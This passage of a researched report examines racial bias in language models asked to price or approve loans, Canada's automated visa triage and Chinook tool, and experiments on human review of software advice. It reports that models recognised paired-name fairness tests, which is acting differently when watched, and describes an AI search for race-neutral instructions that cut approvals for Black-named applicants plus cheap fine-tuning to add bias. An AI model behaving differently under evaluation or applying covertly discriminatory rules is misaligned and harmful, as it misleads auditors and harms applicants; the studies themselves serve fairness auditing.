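| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Command R quoted Black applicants rates almost one percentage point lower when given only their credit scores, but higher rates when given the whole application. Quoting rates and assessing approvals could also give opposite results. When given only a credit score and a stated race, Mistral quoted higher rates to Black applicants with low scores but showed more confidence in approving them. An auditor who checked only approvals would have concluded that the model favoured Black applicants.

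Cook and Kazinnik compare these figures with an earlier estimate of 6.5 basis points for real lending, which accounted for similar financial details. Three of the five models showed a larger gap than that when the application named a university. But Howard and Brigham Young differ in religion and location as well as race, so race may not explain the whole gap.

### Later tests with names alone

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Bank of England researchers, tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications used 15 names associated with Black Americans, 15 associated with white Americans, and 20 credit score bands. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. It approved only the applicant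 with the white-associated name in 12 of these and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in 10.

By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.6 points, so the test would probably have detected a gap as large as the 1.3 points that Bowen and colleagues found with names. However, the researchers randomly drew incomes between $40,000 and $150,000 and loans between $200,000 and $1 million, so many applicants may have had no chance of approval under any name. A name can only change the decision on a borderline application, and this test may have included fewer of those than a lender would receive.

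In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 credit files from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026). None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender showed a clear difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This includes lending, where applicants with Black-associated names scored 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale.

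The models might have behaved well because they recognised a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented four applications together that differed only in the applicant's name, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked later what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They never gave that description for applications presented one at a time, so recognition is a less likely explanation for the results from those applications.

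The tests differ in more than the age of the models, so they don't establish whether newer models are fairer. Llama 3.1 8B charged Black applicants 59 basis points more in Cook and Kazinnik's simplest test but showed no gap when Tripathy and Buckmann changed only the names, so the result for a single model can depend on the test. To find out whether models have improved, researchers would have to give newer ones the same applications and instructions that Bowen and colleagues used in 2024.

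### Equal decisions, different internals

Tripathy and Buckmann also examined Gemma 3's internal calculations. The model kept information linked to race through most of them, although its decisions for Black-named and white-named applications were almost identical. Gemma 3 converts an application into long lists of numbers and revises them through 48 layers. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the numbers for the white-named application from those for the Black-named one, then averaged the results. The average difference grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 near the end, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer.

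To test whether this information could affect a decision, the researchers changed the model's internal activations. They took the typical difference in activations between Black-named and white-named loan applications, multiplied it by as much as 40, and added it while the model processed white-named applications. In the most sensitive layers, this turned almost all of 32 approvals into refusals. Shifting Black-named applications in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, decisions about Black-named applicants changed more easily.

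This suggests that the model can represent race without race affecting its decisions. It doesn't show that an ordinary name would change an outcome, because the average difference was only about 1% of the size of the model's full set of numbers, and multiplying it by 40 makes a far larger change than any name does. The researchers also tried differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But those differences were smaller to begin with, so the same multiplier would have produced a smaller change.

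Their tests of the model's instructions are closer to something a lender might do. They had a second AI model look for underwriting instructions that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants without mentioning race. Four searches produced these results:

| What the instructions emphasised | White-named applicants approved | Black-named applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", including name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
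| Whether name and location fit the area's past homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Professional background | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Resemblance to a familiar, dependable borrower | 19.6% | 17.8% |

A compliance officer who read the first two sets of instructions would probably object to judging people by their names. The problem with the third set would be easier to miss because it concerned careers, but the applications contained no career history. Under the third set, the model approved Black-named applicants half as often as white-named ones.

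An overseer who checks only outcomes can therefore show that a model treats names equally under the instructions tested, but not that it will still do so after the lender rewrites them. Retraining the model can also undo this equal treatment. Tripathy and Buckmann deliberately made the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model biased by training an add-on of 5,888 parameters, for less than a dollar.

They propose that auditors check a model's internals as well as its outcomes. This could show how easily a fair result might become unfair, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their main commercial models. A check that finds nothing could also be misleading. One widely used tool for finding concepts inside a model failed to find race in Gemma 3, even though the other tests had shown that the information was there. And an internal difference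 doesn't harm an applicant unless it changes the decision, just as a loan officer can read the name Lakisha on an application without treating her differently.

Cook and Kazinnik used a similar technique to reduce bias. They identified the pattern of numbers that distinguished Black from white applicants and adjusted it while the model chose an interest rate. This reduced the average size of the gap in rates by about a third across their tests and by about 70% in the best cases. With full applications that stated race, Llama 3.1 70B's average gap fell from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points. Cook and Kazinnik appear to have chosen the strength of the correction using the same applications they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

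A correction can equalize interest rates without lowering them. In one example, it raised the white applicant's rate to match the Black applicant's. A lender could pass a paired test that way without making any Black borrower better off.

### From a test prompt to a real lender

Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use a general model as their underwriter, and Cook and Kazinnik describe their setup as a worst case. The researchers gave the models a short list of facts and usually asked for a number or a single letter in reply. A lender's agent might instead read payslips and letters, ask for missing documents and pass its findings to a separate scoring model. That system could reduce bias by limiting what the language model decides, or add bias when the agent summarises an application.

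Most of these tests have no repayment data, so they can't show whether a model's decisions would have been profitable or prudent. Bowen and colleagues partly addressed this by using 1,000 approved loans whose later performance they could follow. After adjusting for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, they found that GPT-4 Turbo recommended interest rates about 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers when they revealed the borrower's actual race. There was no clear racial difference when they left it out.

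They found no significant difference in missed payments between Black and white borrowers, so there was no sign that the higher rates reflected extra risk. But the estimate was imprecise. Black borrowers' rate of missed payments could plausibly have been anywhere from seven percentage points lower than white borrowers' to nine points higher, and the overall rate was just under 10%. The sample also excluded anyone a lender had refused.

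Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect the results. On full applications that stated race, Mistral charged Black applicants 14 basis points more when Cook and Kazinnik told it that it was a white loan officer, and 7 basis points more when they told it that it was a Black loan officer.

Applicants' own wording can also affect the answer. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had AI models rewrite complaints about financial companies in styles associated with different ages, education levels and social classes, while keeping the facts the same. How often complainants received money differed between groups by at most half a percentage point on average. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites may have changed relevant facts, though the inconsistency remained among those that passed a separate check.

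These were complaints, not loan applications, but a lender's agent that reads explanatory letters could have the same problem. An audit that reports only average gaps would miss it, because a change of wording that helps one applicant may hurt another. When Priest rewrote every complaint in a standard style, GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social class nearly disappeared, but its individual decisions didn't become more consistent.

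### Who can run the test

Software is easier to test with paired applications than a loan officer is. An officer who received Emily's and Lakisha's applications on the same morning would notice that they matched, and one officer could not practically judge thousands of such pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to their five models. *What's in a Name?* (2024) describes audits of this kind as cheap enough to be a routine check before a company releases a model. A lender could also repeat the audit whenever it changed its model or instructions.

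Paired-application testing requires someone with access to the system and a duty to test it. An outside researcher can test a general model but usually doesn't have the lender's instructions, policy rules or scoring model. An applicant sees only one answer. The lender can test everything but may prefer not to, since a gap between paired results would be evidence against it.

Paired tests also avoid a problem with audits of real loans. American law generally bars lenders from collecting the race of people who apply for loans other than mortgages, so *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, had to rely on estimates of borrowers' race. In a paired test, the auditor invents the applicants and can choose their names. However, the audit of real loans found that, among borrowers who posed the same risk, Black borrowers received lower rates on average and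 women received higher rates than men. Changing the names on applications might never reveal such differences, so a duty to audit would need to cover repayment records as well as paired applications. It would also need to specify how large a gap the lender must correct.

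## Visa processing: official documents, applicants' accounts and court cases

Researchers can send a language model thousands of invented loan applications, but they can't lawfully submit invented visa applications to see how a government handles them. Evidence about visa software therefore comes from official documents, applicants' accounts and court cases. Canada has published enough for readers to follow a visitor visa application through most of the process.

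Software in Canada's visa system decides that some applicants are eligible before an officer looks at their files. It can't refuse anyone, and an officer still issues or refuses every visitor visa. But applicants usually don't find out how the software sorted them, and they have no formal way to challenge the sorting.

### How Canada sorts visitor visa applications

A visitor to Canada must be eligible and admissible. Eligibility requirements include having enough money for the trip and convincing the government that the visitor will leave on time. To be admissible, the visitor must pass security and criminal checks. In 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software to sort online applications from China and India. It added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's briefing note for the minister, *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION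 DECISIONS* (2026).

Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about risks and safeguards, for software that makes or recommends decisions about people. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, analysed the assessment for visitor visas. Two other sources fill in details: the department's public explanation, IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, and a law firm's summary of released documents, Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*. Together they describe these steps:

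1. The system takes personal information about the applicant from several sources. The department keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud, so outsiders don't know most of the facts it considers. One that IRCC (2022) has disclosed is whether Canada approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years.
2. The software applies rules that officers wrote. For the first Chinese applications, staff in Beijing drew on statistics, industry trends and past cases.
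3. It then applies rules that a computer program learned from past decisions. The program tried millions of combinations of facts about earlier applicants and kept those that consistently went with the same outcome.
4. If the file is routine, the software approves the applicant's eligibility. It sorts the other files by complexity and sends them to officers.
5. An officer checks whether the applicant is admissible, then issues or refuses the visa.

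The table shows who does what.

| Decision step | Routine file | Any other file |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Software | Software |
| Choosing: is the applicant eligible? | Software approves; an officer can overturn this | Officer |
| Choosing: is the applicant admissible? | Officer | Officer |
| Committing | Officer issues or refuses the visa | Officer issues or refuses the visa |
| Review or appeal | Applicant can ask the department to reconsider, or go to court | Applicant can ask the department to reconsider, or go to court |

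The learned rules form a decision tree, a series of questions that divides applicants into smaller and smaller groups. The first question might be whether someone has visited Canada before, and the next, for repeat visitors, might be how long they stayed. If officers approved nearly everyone in one of the final groups, a new applicant who fits that group counts as routine.

Refusals were a fairly small share of past decisions, which makes accuracy hard to judge. If officers had approved 90 of every 100 applicants, a rule that approved everybody would be right 90% of the time but would miss every refusal. The developers therefore adjusted the mix of approvals and refusals in the training data.

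The learned rules predict whether an officer would approve a similar file, not whether the visitor would leave on time. The department can't find out whether someone it refused would have gone home. If officers were once too suspicious of young single applicants, for example, the rules could keep such people out of the routine group. Lawyers, policy experts, officers and data analysts review the rules before the department uses them, which should catch some of these problems.

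The National Research Council, a government research agency, reviewed the model in 2018 and praised its transparency. It suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the decision tree because people can follow its logic. The review came four years before the system covered the whole world, and before Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review doesn't address everything the directive raises.

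The department continues to check the system by sending a percentage of routine files for full human review, according to IRCC's parliamentary briefing *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). This can reveal applicants whom the software should not have approved, but not those it should have treated as routine and didn't.

### What officers can infer from the sorting

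According to the impact assessment, officers don't know the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis. This is meant to keep the software from influencing them. But an officer who receives a file with eligibility already approved knows that the software classified it as routine, and can work out that it didn't clear the others. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, which suggests that they can tell when a file lacks one.

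Sorting also changes the mix of files that officers read in full. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software classifies 400 as routine, and officers refuse 200 of the remaining 600. Canada's overall refusal rate is one in five, but the rate among files that officers assess for eligibility is one in three. An officer who handles only those files may come to expect a problem in each one.

Meurrens Law describes the original groups as low, medium and high risk, while the department's public explanation divides files into "routine" and "complex". The difference in wording could matter, because a self-employed applicant with income from three countries has a complex file but isn't necessarily a risk.

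A separate program learns patterns from cases in which officers confirmed fraud, such as forged documents, and the department uses those patterns to pick out new applications for verification. According to the IRCC briefing note, officers who decide applications don't receive the program's output directly, and the program doesn't put a red flag on the file. This should protect applicants better than a visible warning would, although an officer may still notice that a colleague has asked for extra checks.

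### Whether the software makes decisions

The department has described the software differently at different times. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists overseas visitor visas under "Automated decision making". After lawyers blamed automation for a rise in court cases, the minister's press secretary, Taous Ait, denied that AI had any part in decisions (Global News, 2026).

| Where the wording appears | Wording |
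|---|---|
| IRCC's list of tools | "Automatically approves eligibility of routine applications" |
| IRCC's public explanation | Some tools help officers "by making some decisions in the application review process" |
| IRCC's briefing note for the minister | "Our tools do not refuse applications." |
| Ait's statement in Global News | "AI plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications." |

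Software can approve eligibility without refusing anyone, so the first three statements are compatible. Ait's statement is accurate only if approving eligibility doesn't count as a decision or if rules learned from data don't count as AI. In 2023, however, the government told Parliament, in a reply published on openparliament.ca, that it used AI to identify routine visitor visa applications and help determine eligibility. IRCC has written that a similar tool, which handles requests from visitors already in Canada, "can decide that an applicant is eligible".

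Ait may have been thinking of refusals, since she then said that trained officers make all of them. That narrower claim fits the other documents. The briefing note has a similar problem. It denies that the department uses "intelligent automation", which it describes as using AI for learning and decision-making, but it lists predictive analytics for triage among the department's AI technologies.

Canada automates more of the decision in two other programmes than it does for visitor visas. IRCC says that software "makes the final approval decision on some applications" for electronic travel authorisations, which most travellers who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada. Software also did this under a temporary programme for people fleeing Ukraine. A person can therefore get permission to travel to Canada without any officer considering the case. Both systems used only rules that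 officers had written.

Visa software that can approve but not refuse works much like CLUES, the mortgage system Countrywide introduced in 1993. This limit gives applicants some protection, because a wrong classification can't produce a refusal by itself. But an applicant the software should have approved and didn't waits longer, and the officer who then decides may be in a hurry.

### How much time the software saves

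IRCC announced in January 2022 that it could assess routine files 87% faster with the system. In a briefing to Parliament that May, it specified that the figure applied to the eligibility assessment. An officer still has to check the applicant's background, so the whole application won't be processed 87% faster.

If "87% faster" means 87% less time, a ten-minute eligibility check would take 1.3 minutes. In the invented group of 1,000 applicants, 400 routine files would then save 58 hours. Officers could spend that time on the other 600 files, or almost six extra minutes per file. If the department instead had each officer handle more applications, the complex files would get no extra attention.

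The department says it wants officers to focus on complex cases. It also said it had processed record numbers of applications, so some of the time saved may have gone into processing more applications. To show that complex cases benefit, the department would have to publish how long officers spent on them before and after it introduced the software.

The system is cheap. The department spent about 15 million Canadian dollars on advanced analytics over five years, mostly on salaries and computer systems. By January 2022, it had sorted more than a million visitor visa applications. Even if all the money had gone to visitor visas, the cost would be less than $15 per application.

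Das and colleagues point out that the people who benefit most already had simple applications. A repeat visitor may get a visa in time for a wedding, while someone with an unusual income keeps waiting. This is a fair criticism of how the department distributes the gains, but it doesn't justify making the repeat visitor wait too. The department could set a time target for deciding complex applications, so that those applicants also benefit from the time saved.

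### The spreadsheet that officers use

Officers also use Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool the department introduced in 2018. It copies information from the main case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can see many applications on one screen and complete some administrative steps for all of them at once. Officers can set "risk indicators" and flag particular words to find files that may need attention.

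Chinook also has a refusal notes generator, which supplies standard wording. When officers open the tool, they see a message, quoted by Meurrens Law, with a warning that it "does not replace reviewing documents" and an instruction to write an individual note if the standard one doesn't fit.

The department says that Chinook doesn't use AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. That seems to be correct, but a spreadsheet can still change how officers decide. If an applicant's letter explains why her bank balance fell last month, an officer who sees only a column with the balance has to open the letter to find the explanation. The generator makes it easy to refuse the application without doing so.

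In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Jagannathan reports that Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. For a file with 40 pages of bank statements, letters and other documents, two minutes allows three seconds a page. However, an average can hide large differences. If officers spent one minute on 60% of files and three and a half minutes on the rest, the average would still be two minutes, but even the longer time would be too short to read 40 pages carefully.

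Cassandra Fultz, who works at an immigration firm, told Jagannathan that she regularly sees refusals which state only that the purpose of a trip "is not consistent with a temporary stay". According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department already includes officers' decision notes with refusal letters. These notes should help applicants when the officer has written something specific, but not when the notes only repeat the standard wording in the letter.

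### A refusal based on the wrong job

In February 2026, Canada refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The refusal letter said her duties didn't match the work experience she claimed. It described those duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and programming. She had never done such work or mentioned it in her application.

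*When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) summarises the case, which the Toronto Star first reported in March. The letter disclosed that the department had used generative AI, software that produces new text, to help review the application, and stated that an officer had verified everything the AI generated. Adé's lawyer asked how anyone could have read that description and believed it matched his client. He asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

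The department's rules were supposed to prevent this. The IRCC briefing note, dated the same month as the refusal, bars generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". But it also says the department uses generative AI to create summaries. An earlier version of IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* said the department was only exploring such uses, for research and policy work. Even a summary that looks like clerical help supplies the facts for a decision if the officer relies on it without reading the original.

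It isn't clear how the wrong duties got into the letter. The AI may have made them up, or someone may have confused two files. Either way, the officer's check missed an obvious error. If the summary had described Adé as a laboratory technician, the mistake would have been much harder for an officer to notice, and perhaps for a reporter too. One case can't show how often this happens, but experiments on human reviewers give a better idea of how often people accept a machine's mistakes.

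The disclaimer helped, because without it Adé might never have learned that AI was involved. The department would help applicants more if it also sent them the summary, because they can recognise a false description of their own jobs faster than anyone else can.

### What applicants learn from each other

Das and colleagues compared the official documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read the relevant groups themselves. Three of the 42 topics, with about 5% of the posts (roughly 160), dealt specifically with visitor visas. News reports that cite "thousands of posts" therefore greatly overstate how many concern the visitor visa system.

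The paper's title comes from a forum post about a traveller who wanted to change planes in Canada on his way to Japan. He declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours, and an officer refused him partly because his finances were insufficient. "Is this not enough?" his friend asked. Other forum users answered questions like this by advising applicants to show that they owned property, get a letter from an employer or avoid hinting at plans to immigrate.

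The researchers identify three asymmetries, or gaps between how the department describes its system and how applicants experience it:

| Asymmetry | Official account | What applicants described |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (who knows how decisions work) | Reviewers can inspect the decision tree and its records | Guessing how much money is enough from other people's results |
| Jurisdictional (where the applicant stands) | The same procedures apply to everyone | Wondering whether a passport, an American visa or a local visa office makes a difference |
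| Temporal-relational (what waiting does to people) | Effects are moderate and reversible | Missing weddings, job offers or a parent's help after a birth |

The third gap is between the official impact rating and what a decision may mean to an applicant. The assessment gives the system level 2 on a four-level scale and rates its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". One woman, whose baby was due in November, had applied again after an earlier refusal for her parents to visit during her pregnancy. She could reapply after another refusal, but the baby might have been born by then.

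Some of the gaps come from the questionnaire's design. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a written explanation, and most of the others need little more than a yes or no. It refers to bias testing by gender but has little on nationality or wealth. Applicants often ask about both, and the department uses separate models for China, India and all other countries. The department told Jagannathan that officers assess applications consistently regardless of country.

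There is reason to check whether the triage system produces uneven results. In 2022, a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was one reason for low approval rates among French-speaking African students, which had fallen as low as 27%. By 2023, the rate was 34%, compared with 38% for English-speaking Africans. These figures show that past decisions by people can be a poor model for software to copy. They don't show that the learned rules for visitor visas discriminate, because they cover study permits, which the department sorts only with rules written by officers. Jagannathan reports that no comparable independent review has examined the triage system for uneven results.

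Das and colleagues don't claim that Reddit posts represent all applicants. People who get a visa quickly have less reason to post, and the researchers couldn't collect deleted posts. More importantly, the posts describe refusals and delays, not the software. An officer's refusal in 1995 could have been just as puzzling. The study is good evidence that the department's transparency efforts don't reach applicants, but it doesn't show that triage caused their problems.

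Guesswork can also make the system worse. If applicants believe a certain bank balance guarantees a visa, some will borrow money to reach it for a day, which gives officers more reason to distrust every balance they see. Alota reports in *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle* that applicants and their representatives increasingly write letters and forms with generative AI, and that the department has found fraudulent applications produced this way. AI can help an honest applicant who writes poor English, but it also makes a well-written letter weaker evidence that a story is true.

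### No appeal against a label

An applicant can ask the department to reconsider a refusal, but "there is no formal mechanism" to challenge the sorting itself, lawyer Yameena Ansari told Jagannathan. Applicants can request their records, but these contain no simple note of whether automated triage was involved. Moayyed says she has seen risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. The indicators may be rare or may not always be recorded in the notes.

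The borrower in the SCHUFA case faced a similar problem when a scoring company shaped a lender's decision but said the lender was responsible. Here, one department both sorts applications and decides them, so it could easily tell an applicant how it sorted the file without revealing its secret rules. A sentence such as "our system did not approve your eligibility automatically, so an officer assessed it in full" would tell a fraudster almost nothing.

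An applicant might still gain little from challenging the label alone. Even if a court ordered that a file be labeled routine, an officer could overturn the eligibility approval and refuse the visa. The label matters most when it causes a long delay or leads an officer to look for problems, and both are hard to prove without the records.

### What judges have ruled

Refused applicants can ask Canada's Federal Court to review a decision. The court checks whether the process was fair and whether the reasons make sense in light of the evidence. It can send the case back for a new decision, but it doesn't decide whether the applicant deserves a visa. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five rulings that involved Chinook.

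| Case | Complaint | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | AI helped refuse a work permit through Chinook | An officer made the decision, and whether AI was used doesn't determine if it was reasonable |
| *Raja* (2023) | Chinook made the assessment unfair | The applicant had no evidence that it caused the officer to miss anything |
| *Safarian* (2023) | A study permit refusal used standard wording | Standard wording is allowed, but these reasons were illogical |
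| *Khosravi* (2023) | The officer ignored a detailed study plan | The officer didn't consider the plan properly, though Chinook didn't necessarily cause this |
| *Mehrara* (2024) | Refusals of a study permit and a related visitor visa ignored detailed evidence | The officer didn't explain why the evidence was unconvincing |

In another case, *Luk* (2024), a judge held that processing applications with algorithms or AI is not unfair in itself, according to Meurrens Law. Applicants are therefore better off challenging the reasons for a decision than the use of software. Focusing on the reasons is sensible in one respect, because a bad decision is just as bad when a person makes it without software. It also lets applicants win without knowing how the software works.

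But some errors don't appear in the officer's reasons. Suppose an officer refuses someone after seeing a mistaken risk indicator, then writes a plausible note about weak family ties. The court could find the note reasonable and never learn about the indicator. In *Mehrara*, the judge warned that systematically deleting material that Chinook generates may not be best practice, especially when it includes risk indicators. The department deleted similar material during a 2021 trial with applications from spouses, purging the software's reports after officers had used them. *Raja* requires an applicant to show how the tool affected the decision, but the department may no longer have the evidence.

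### More cases in court

People brought about 6,400 immigration cases to the Federal Court in 2020, 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025. They filed more than 6,600 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global News. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 26,400, so the growth may have stopped for now. The court has 44 judges, so the 2025 filings averaged more than 630 per judge.

Immigration lawyers partly blame automation for cursory and mistaken decisions. Jacqueline Bonisteel told reporters that officers spend less time on each file and give "canned lines", whereas they used to show some sign that they had read the evidence. Nalini Reddy said an officer refused a client because the woman's family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. The client's partner was Canadian, but her children, friends and other relatives were all in the Philippines. Reddy says such mistakes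 used to be unusual but are now common.

Ait denied that technology explains the rise. She pointed to record numbers of decisions and said the government receives more applications than its immigration limits allow it to accept. Paul Crampton, then the court's chief justice, also linked the rise to growing demand to come to Canada, which leads to more refusals. Bonisteel agreed that demand and tighter limits could be part of the reason.

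Counting court cases can't settle this disagreement, because a higher number of refusals could produce a similar increase in lawsuits even if officers decide as well as before. In an invented example, if refusals rose from 200,000 to 800,000 a year and the share of refused applicants who sued stayed at 3%, filings would rise from 6,000 to 24,000.

The timing also gives little evidence about whether the tools led to more court cases. The department had used both Chinook and automated triage since 2018, yet court filings in 2020 were in line with the previous decade. The jump in 2021 came before triage covered visitor visas from all countries. But the pandemic disrupted travel and visa processing in 2020, and could have delayed cases over poor decisions.

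The department automated different programmes at different times, which allows a better test. It introduced software in spring 2021 for spouses already in Canada, in October 2022 for visitors who wanted to extend their stay, and in late 2023 for young people on working holidays. Researchers could compare the share of refusals challenged in court before and after each change, and the share of those challenges that succeeded. If automation caused the rise, both shares should go up after each programme was automated. Researchers would also have to separate the effects of triage from those of Chinook, since the lawyers' complaints about standard wording mostly concern Chinook.

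If the lawyers are right, some of the time officers save is offset by more work for judges and longer delays for applicants. Andrew Koltun, another lawyer, told reporters about an Afghan client who won in court after an officer had overlooked evidence. A second officer copied the first refusal and repeated the mistake, so the client had to sue again. More than a year and a half later, he still had no hearing date. The second officer could have copied the refusal without AI, and sorting files faster wouldn't have helped the client.

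### Secrecy in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. It dropped the tool in August 2020 after two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged it in court. Like Canada's system, the tool sorted files before an officer decided. But British officers could see the rating, which put applicants of some nationalities at a disadvantage before anyone had read their applications.

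Campaigners say that newer British systems are even harder to examine. Open Rights Group's *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’* (October 2026) announced a report on software that prioritises immigration cases, estimates asylum seekers' ages and rates suspected sham marriages red or green. Officials often cite national security when refusing requests for information about such tools.

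Most of these tools are for asylum or enforcement, so they reveal little about how Britain now handles tourist visas. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* describes a report's warning that AI summaries of asylum interviews can be inaccurate or add information that wasn't in the original. This concern applies more widely, and Adé's refusal letter seems to contain the same kind of error.

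Open Rights Group campaigns against this use of AI, so it is unlikely to have chosen examples that favour the government. But the secrecy it complains about also prevents the Home Office from showing that the tools work. Pete Wishart, an MP who wrote a foreword to the report, wants the government to tell asylum seekers when it uses AI in their cases, so that they can challenge the output.

*AI, Immigration And The Data-Driven Border State* (2026), by the law firm Withers, says that governments have mainly used automated systems to sort applications for staff, but that Britain and other countries could move towards more automatic decisions. It also warns that these systems often assume their data is correct, so an employer's old mistake about someone's job title could look like a lie by the applicant.

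### American plans and practice

In June 2026, the American homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told lawmakers that his department was building automated systems for legal immigration and would launch the first within 30 days. IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026) reports that the department would start with the backlog in DACA, which protects from deportation some people who came to the United States as children. DACA doesn't grant visas, and State Department officers decide visa applications at consulates. The plan is therefore not evidence that software will decide visitor visas.

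Mullin also wanted software that wouldn't let people submit a form until they had completed it correctly. This could spare applicants months of delay over a missing date. It could also stop people from applying if their circumstances don't fit the form, such as those from a country that doesn't issue birth certificates, unless they can leave a question blank and explain why.

There is no public evidence that software alone decides visas at consulates, but officials may use AI for translation and to review the quality of decisions afterwards, according to Mondaq. Applicants may now have to explain small differences between a visa form, an old CV and a LinkedIn profile, because software can compare all three in seconds.

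A US visa officer who isn't satisfied that an applicant qualifies can refuse the visa under a general provision, section 214(b), without explaining the decision in detail. Canada's standard refusal wording is hardly more informative, but Canada at least publishes a list of its tools and tells applicants that it sorts their files.

### Checks before a government sees the file

Many governments pay VFS Global, a private company, to handle the paperwork for visa applications. It now uses AI to copy information from passports and hotel bookings into application forms, according to ITWeb (2026). Other software checks whether the documents meet the stated requirements. VFS Global says it combines these tools with human checks and gives applicants feedback. It also says nobody outside a government can guarantee approval.

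The company has good reason to automate. Its South African business handled 34% more applications in 2025 than in 2024. Its tools could also catch an expired passport or a missing bank statement before the applicant pays for a useless trip to an appointment, and fixing the problem early may prevent a refusal.

A mistake at this stage can also affect how a government's system handles the application. If the software reads a hotel booking for 3 August as 8 March, an officer may see dates that contradict the flight and suspect a false itinerary. Sorting software would probably not classify that file as routine, even if it worked as intended. The applicant can catch the error by reading the completed form before submitting it, provided that VFS Global shows them every field its software filled in.

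## Experiments on human reviewers and on people who delegate

The Canadian officer who refused Kémy Adé permanent residence missed an obvious mistake. Experiments can help show how often reviewers miss such mistakes, because researchers can compare each recommendation with what the applicant later did.

In the largest experiment on lending and hiring, professionals rejected almost half of the software's advice, yet they accepted biased advice as readily as fair advice. Review worked better when people saw the software's reasons or made their own estimate before seeing its answer. Other experiments found that people who wouldn't personally cheat were often willing to let a machine cheat for them.

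### Two ways to review badly

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a driver follows a navigation system down an unsuitable road. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when following it would lead to a better decision. One reviewer can make both errors. An underwriter might accept a payslip figure that the software misread, then reject its advice to approve a good borrower because he distrusts self-employed people.

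The numbers in this example are invented. Software makes recommendations on 10,000 loan files, and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each file catches 40% of the errors and misses 300. The reviewer also overturns 2% of the correct recommendations. When the lender halves the time per file, the share of errors caught falls to 25%.

| | Four minutes per file | Two minutes per file |
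|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 200 | 125 |
| Errors missed | 300 | 375 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 190 | 190 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 490 | 565 |
| Staff time | 667 hours | 333 hours |

At four minutes per file, 667 hours of review reduce the number of wrong decisions by only ten. At two minutes, roughly what one lawyer's figures suggest for Canadian visa officers, review produces worse results than no review. But the lender spends 2.7 hours per error caught instead of 3.3, so a manager who tracked only that figure would think the shorter review was more efficient.

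Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if:

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct recommendations overturned

In this example, review does more harm than good if the reviewer overturns more than 2.1% of the correct recommendations. If the software improves and only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the limit falls to 0.4%. Reviewers therefore have to be more selective about what they overturn as the software improves, and they may find it harder to stay alert when 99 files out of 100 are fine. The rule counts all errors equally, so a lender that considers wrongful refusals worse than defaults would have to give them more weight.

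### Professionals with fair and biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The participants were 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who worked in banking or human resources. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to.

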